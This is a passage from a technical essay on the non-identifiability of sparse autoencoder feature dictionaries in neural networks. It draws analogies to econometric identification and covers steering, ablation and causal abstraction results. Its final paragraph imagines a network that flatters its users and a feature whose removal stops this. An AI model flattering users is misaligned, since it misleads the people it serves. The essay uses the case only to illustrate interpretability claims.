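Training can move an SAE away from the true dictionary when the researcher allows too few features per passage. Suppose that of ten passages, six are both French and legal, one is only French, one is only legal, and two are neither. The French direction is (1, 0) and the legal direction is (0, 1). The network uses 1.4 features per passage on average, but the researcher allows the SAE only one. With the true dictionary, the SAE has to leave out either French or legal in each of the six mixed passages, and the average squared error is 0.6. If the two columns tilt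 towards each other, to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the average error falls to about 0.1. Even a tiny tilt reduces the error, so training that started at the true dictionary would move away from it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing in SAEs trained on 50 artificial features, about 11 of which were active at a time. An SAE with the correct number of active features recovered all 50. With only 5 active, every learned feature was a mixture of true features, but the average squared error was lower than the true dictionary's (2.73 compared with 4.88). They also proved that when the number is too low, the true dictionary is not a local optimum. The dictionary with the lowest error is then wrong, so neither better training nor more runs would help.

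Too many active features can also do harm. With 18 active, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a more severe case from another experiment on artificial data. When the number of active features rose from 20 to 50, the share of features that a top-k SAE recovered fell from 98 to 23 per cent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the number of active features during training. SAEs that started with 20 and moved down to 11 found the true features, while those that started with 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones. In both cases the true dictionary fitted the data best at the final setting of 11, so training caused the errors here.

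To find the right number of active features for a real network, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the columns of the dictionary overlap, because mixtures of the same features tend to point in similar directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply when the number of active features fell below about 200. SAEs near that number were also best at detecting labelled concepts using only a few features. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100 active features, so they conclude that most SAEs are too sparse. They say their measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one.

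Song and colleagues suggest choosing the number of active features that makes runs agree most, and in their artificial data this also led to the true features. But for GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the number from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5 to 12 per cent. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. These experiments do not all use the same networks, so their results may not conflict. Still, a researcher who chose the sparsity level that made features most stable might get features that are repeatable because the SAE is too sparse to learn the right ones.

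### When the architecture changes

If different types of SAE were only different ways of estimating the same dictionary, they should find the same features. Hindupur and colleagues tested this by working out which assumptions about a network's concepts are built into each type. In a standard SAE, and in a variant called JumpReLU that learns an activation threshold for each feature, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these types can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from the others. In a top-k SAE, only the k features with the highest activations stay active for each input, so concepts need to differ in direction. Because k is the same for every input, this type suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions.

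Real networks seem to break both assumptions. Some language networks arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. Some concepts also depend on the activation vector's length, so no flat boundary separates them. In experiments with artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed the concepts that did not fit their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that the types of SAE are not interchangeable.

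Architecture also affects how well runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on the weights | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

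The hierarchical type uses one dictionary trained to work at several sparsity levels. The standard SAE is by far the most repeatable, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more across training runs than top-k SAEs did.

Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia, where top-k SAEs agreed more than standard ones. This may be partly because their standard SAE had many features that were rarely active. Such features seldom match between runs, so they lower the average agreement over the whole dictionary.

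## Does direct access to the network remove the economists' difficulty?

The comparison with economics is weak in one obvious way, because economists could rarely experiment. In the fruit market, the government could not try out its tax before adopting it. A researcher who studies a neural network knows every weight, can run the same input as often as necessary, and can change any number in any activation to see what happens to the output. The researcher can test a thousand such changes in an afternoon and undo them all.

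Economists also never observe the shifts in demand and supply, whereas the network researcher can read the whole activation. On this view, identification is a problem for people who have only passive data, and it does not apply to interpretability researchers.

Direct access does remove the difficulty for many questions. Suppose a researcher asks what a network would output if the activation at some layer were (4, 2) instead of (3, 1). Running the later layers on (4, 2) gives the exact answer, without any identifying assumption. The researcher needs a dictionary only to say which features changed between (3, 1) and (4, 2). *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly notes that we understand a network completely at the level of its implementation, but that it isn't obvious how to turn this into high-level understanding.

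### Ablation and steering

To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts its weight times its direction from the activation and runs the later layers on what remains. To steer with a feature, the researcher sets its weight to a chosen value, which amounts to adding a multiple of its direction. Many researchers steer without an SAE, using a steering vector such as the average activation on formal prompts minus the average on informal ones.

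These experiments provide evidence that we can't get by comparing learned directions with true features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that even when every learned direction matches a true feature, the match is only a correlation. It doesn't show that changing the feature would change the output in the way its label implies.

The difficulty is that a researcher can add a vector along any direction. Suppose again that French is (1, 0) and legal is (0, 1), and that the rival dictionary has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding (1, 1) to the activation (3, 1) gives (4, 2). Under the first dictionary, this raises the French and legal weights by one each, while under the second it raises the weight on a single feature for French legal text from 2 to 3. If the network then writes something more like a French contract, the result is consistent with both descriptions.

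The tax differs from ablation because officials can define a tax without knowing the demand curve. The true and false equations therefore give different predictions about the same event. Ablating the first feature is a different event in each dictionary, so each dictionary's predictions can be correct for its own experiments.

Different directions can have the same effect on the output, so the effect doesn't determine which direction produced it. Suppose the output depends only on the first number of the activation minus the second. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (2, 1), or as adding (0, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0). Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove more generally that adding a direction the output doesn't respond to leaves a steering vector's effect unchanged. Their proof assumes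 that the output responds linearly, which is approximately true only for small changes. The directions that have no effect may also vary from prompt to prompt.

They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector hardly changed how strongly the text showed the trait, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. This is weak evidence, because the added vectors had length 1 and the steering vectors may have been much longer. If a steering vector had length 10, the addition would have turned it by less than 6 degrees.

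Venkatesh and Kurapath used different methods to extract two sentiment vectors for Llama, and the vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart. Steering with one or the other gave sentiment scores that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. But the scores would also have been similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

### The same instruction in two dictionaries

Squires and Ravikumar note that when two SAEs extract different concepts from the same network, the same instruction about a concept changes the activation in two different ways. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) measured how much the results differ. Li trained five SAEs from different random starts in each of three settings, using the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired each sampled feature with its closest match in each of the other SAEs. Li then ablated the feature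 and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the sampled feature.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Average active features | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
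| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when Li used SAEs with random directions or shuffled the matches, so the successes were not due to chance, and many ablations have similar effects in more than one training run. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, ablating a feature would usually give a substantially different result from ablating its counterpart in another SAE.

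The failures may have occurred because the other SAE had split the feature into several pieces. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features to the original one. This raised the number of passes only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Dictionary width mattered more. At layer 11 of DINOv2, SAEs with 6,144 features passed 41 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those with half as many.

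Two features that point the same way may still have different effects, because they may be active on different parts of an image. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs that were similar in both their encoder and decoder directions still failed.

An ambiguity that is harmless when comparing features can cause errors when a researcher intervenes on them. A feature and its exact opposite match a true feature equally well, so programs that compare dictionaries often ignore the sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a steering program that also ignored it. In one check, the program pushed a feature the wrong way, into a region where the output could not respond, and recorded an effect of exactly zero.

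### What must stay the same

Hurwicz's definition requires that changing one feature have an effect and also leave the other mechanisms as they were, over a stated class of interventions. Every network meets the second requirement in one sense, because editing an activation changes no weights. The later layers still apply the same computation to their inputs, unlike the growers, who revised their expectations when the government promised them a fixed price. But this is true under every dictionary, so it can't help a researcher choose between dictionaries.

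A more useful test is whether a feature's effect stays the same when the researcher changes the other features. Suppose the activation is (a, b), and the later layers compute

y = max(0, a − 2) + max(0, b − 2)

Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 1 to y, whatever b is. The same activation can also be written as s(1, 1) + t(1, −1), so that a = s + t and b = s − t. Raising s from 2 to 3 adds 2 to y when t is 0, but only 1 when t is 2. The effect of one blended feature depends on the other, which gives the researcher a reason to prefer the original dictionary. The fit to the activations could not provide that reason.

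The test depends on the output being nonlinear. If y were 2a + b, both dictionaries would pass. Both would also pass for some nonlinear outputs, such as a² + b², which equals 2s² + 2t². This resembles the problem with independent components, where the data could determine the shocks only if their distribution had a suitable shape.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features for separate concepts can be manipulated separately. They generated sentences from a grammar with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Using three types of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, they chose the feature that most increased each concept value, such as "science". They then set that feature to five times its highest weight in the training data and measured all the concepts at the last layer with probes,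 simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from an activation.

Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.62, depending on the SAE and the network. A score of 0.25 means that the other concepts together changed four times as much as the intended one, although any single one could have changed less. Their independence score measures how far a concept responds to its own feature and not to the features for other concepts. It averaged between 0.21 and 0.42. A few features scored much higher than these averages.

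Tests without interventions had not revealed this. Most features had seemed to represent only one concept, and the probes showed that the network's activations represented the four concepts separately. So a feature that detects a concept well may work poorly for changing it.

The features may still meet Hurwicz's definition despite the low scores. A structural variable can affect many things, as rain changes both the price and the quantity of fruit. A network trained on ordinary text might treat science writing as less emotional, in which case steering towards science ought to affect sentiment. The intervention was also very large. Five times the highest weight seen in training is like a price that nobody has ever paid, so the results may be a poor guide to what the feature does within its normal range.

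Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00), so each feature's effect hardly depended on the other. This looks like the stability that Hurwicz required, but any other pair of directions would have shown it too if the network responded almost linearly over this range.

Stability across inputs is harder to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect of steering varied with the input and the wording of the prompt, and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Researchers who call a feature structural should therefore say which inputs and which changes the claim covers.

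### Exclusions from the wiring

Access to the weights offers something closer to the Cowles method. Suppose an activation in two dimensions is

h = a d₁ + b d₂

where a and b are the network's variables and d₁ and d₂ are their unknown directions. One unit in a later layer computes the first number of h minus the second, so its readout is (1, −1). Its value is a times the readout of d₁ plus b times the readout of d₂. If b doesn't affect this unit, the readout of d₂ must be zero, so d₂ lies along (1, 1). Another unit reads only the second number, so its readout is (0, 1). If a doesn't affect that unit, d₁ lies along (1, 0).

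The activation (3, 1) then has a = 2 and b = 1, and the two units return these values. These are proper exclusion restrictions, and they would also rule out the prankster's substitution. If someone replaced d₂ with the blend (1.5, 1), a one-unit increase in b would change the first unit by half a unit, which the restriction forbids.

But every readout in two dimensions ignores some direction. A researcher can prove from the weights that the first unit gives the same value for (3, 1) and (4, 2), but not that their difference, (1, 1), is one of the network's variables. If a third unit read only the first number, it would ignore (0, 1), and the researcher would have three candidate directions and three ways to pair them. Thurstone's investigators faced the same choice when they required one zero in each column without specifying where.

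Calling an ignored direction a variable therefore requires a further reason, which might be that many units ignore it. In three dimensions, each readout ignores a plane, and any two planes through the origin share a line. If a third plane contains the same line, that coincidence needs explaining, much as it does when an overidentifying restriction passes its test. In 768 dimensions, any 767 readouts share an ignored direction, so the overlap becomes informative only when a 768th readout ignores it too. Some overlap also comes from the network's design, because a component that reads only 64 numbers from a 768-dimensional activation has to ignore at least 704 dimensions.

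Exact exclusions also become scarce when features outnumber dimensions. If 4,096 features share 768 dimensions and any 768 of the features are linearly independent, a single readout can ignore at most 767 features and must respond at least slightly to the other 3,329. A researcher would have to treat small responses as zero, which can cause large errors, as economists found with rain and the demand for fruit.

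Exclusions can also apply to relations between the features. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues assume that the concepts at each word depend linearly on one another and on the concepts at earlier words. They prove that without further restrictions, the dictionary is determined only up to an invertible mixing matrix, as in the Cowles theorem. The concepts become unique, apart from order and scale, if the relations between concepts at the same word have zeros in suitable places. One sufficient condition is that each concept either influences no others or influences at least one that no other concept influences. The relations they found in real networks are reported to meet such conditions approximately, but their method favours sparse relations, so this is poor evidence that the network's own relations are sparse.

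In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues use a different kind of restriction, based on the network's behaviour. They imagine asking a network whether the person in a short biography earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for doctors and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. Goyal and colleagues assume that, for each concept, two classes of behaviour differ only in that concept. With a further assumption about how concepts affect behaviour, this identifies the concepts up to order and scale. On artificial data, the average correlation between learned and true concepts was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for methods without the assumption. However, they built the data to satisfy the assumption, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify it in their case study of how networks refuse harmful requests.

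### When any algorithm fits

Another reason to call a direction a variable is that it behaves like one in an algorithm people already understand. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system, gives a precise meaning to "behaves like one".

In one task, a network must say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this checks the first pair, then the second, and then compares the two answers. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher chooses a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations mapped to the first answer with their values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. This is close to the kind of intervention Hurwicz had in mind.

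The result depends heavily on which maps the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, under five assumptions. The most important are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to any output. A flexible map can then recover the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variable, and store the answer where the researcher expects to find it. When the researcher replaces that variable's value, the reverse map chooses an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The network therefore agrees perfectly with the algorithm, even though the map calculated the variable.

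Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. For the matching task, they trained maps for a small network with random weights and correctly predicted the effects of interventions more than 80 per cent of the time. They then tested Pythia language networks on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the network has to name the recipient. Their maps predicted the effects perfectly for networks of every size they tested, even when the networks had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. For one algorithm that merely copies part of the input, however, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, which they attribute to a map that was still too simple.

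The results changed when Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps. For the largest Pythia network they tested, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only after full training. Linearity therefore works like an identifying restriction, and it needs a justification from outside the experiment. Researchers often cite the hypothesis that networks store information in linear form, but Sutter and colleagues list several studies that found concepts stored in other ways.

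Linearity may not be enough either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps find features that imitate a hypothesised variable by linking causally unrelated parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between an algorithm and a network, with correct predictions for every intervention, does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

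The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem when they argued that, on a naive account of what it means to run a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Many people assumed that stricter causal requirements would solve it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a new version of this problem, and concludes that an account of explanation based purely on interventions is not enough to rule out the trivial maps.

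### An economy and a network

Experiments on networks are much better than anything economists had, but they don't supply the missing restriction by themselves. Several other differences remain.

| | Economy | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | rare, costly and hard to undo | cheap, exact and easy to undo |
| Detailed mechanism | mostly unknown | every weight known |
| Latent variables | shifts that nobody observes | a new description of an activation that anyone can observe |
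| Response to intervention | people may change their rules | the weights stay the same |
| Choice of variables | mostly settled before the analysis | what the analysis is trying to find |

The first four rows are somewhat encouraging for network researchers, but the last is more troublesome. Koopmans could assume that buyers respond to price in some definite way, even if the data couldn't show how. There may be no comparable fact about a network's features. If the later layers responded linearly to everything in a plane of activations, and the earlier layers favoured no directions in that plane, nothing in the computation would make one pair of directions the true pair, so an investigator's failure to find it would not be due to missing information.

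Interpretability researchers don't agree on what they are looking for. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability is guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand, but the field has no shared formal definition of one. Barez and colleagues list the question of interpretation versus truth among the field's open problems.

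A realist holds that some features are variables the network uses, whether or not anyone finds them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) states this view clearly, defining features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be separated into simpler factors, and comparing them to the cells of an organism. For a realist, the identification problem remains in full, because a dictionary has to be both unique and true. But a realist doesn't have to believe in single directions. Some groups of features recur across training runs only as subspaces, so a realist could say that the network uses the subspace and the researcher chooses the directions within it.

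An instrumentalist treats a dictionary as a tool for describing and controlling a network, and judges it by how well it works. Ordinary scientific practice gives this view some support. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that descriptions of a network at different levels can serve different explanatory goals. Two dictionaries that divide the same activations differently could then each be good for a different purpose.

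Instrumentalists need not find the true dictionary, but they still have to ask which of their claims depend on the dictionary they chose. Some claims may not depend on it. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics and found that features from different SAE runs matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but that a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained.

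Suppose that subtracting a feature found in one dictionary stops a network from flattering its users, and that another equally accurate dictionary doesn't contain that feature. An instrumentalist can still report that subtracting this vector stops the flattery, because anyone can repeat the experiment without accepting either dictionary. A researcher who claims that the network has a flattery variable, and that the experiment removed it, would need a reason to prefer the first dictionary.
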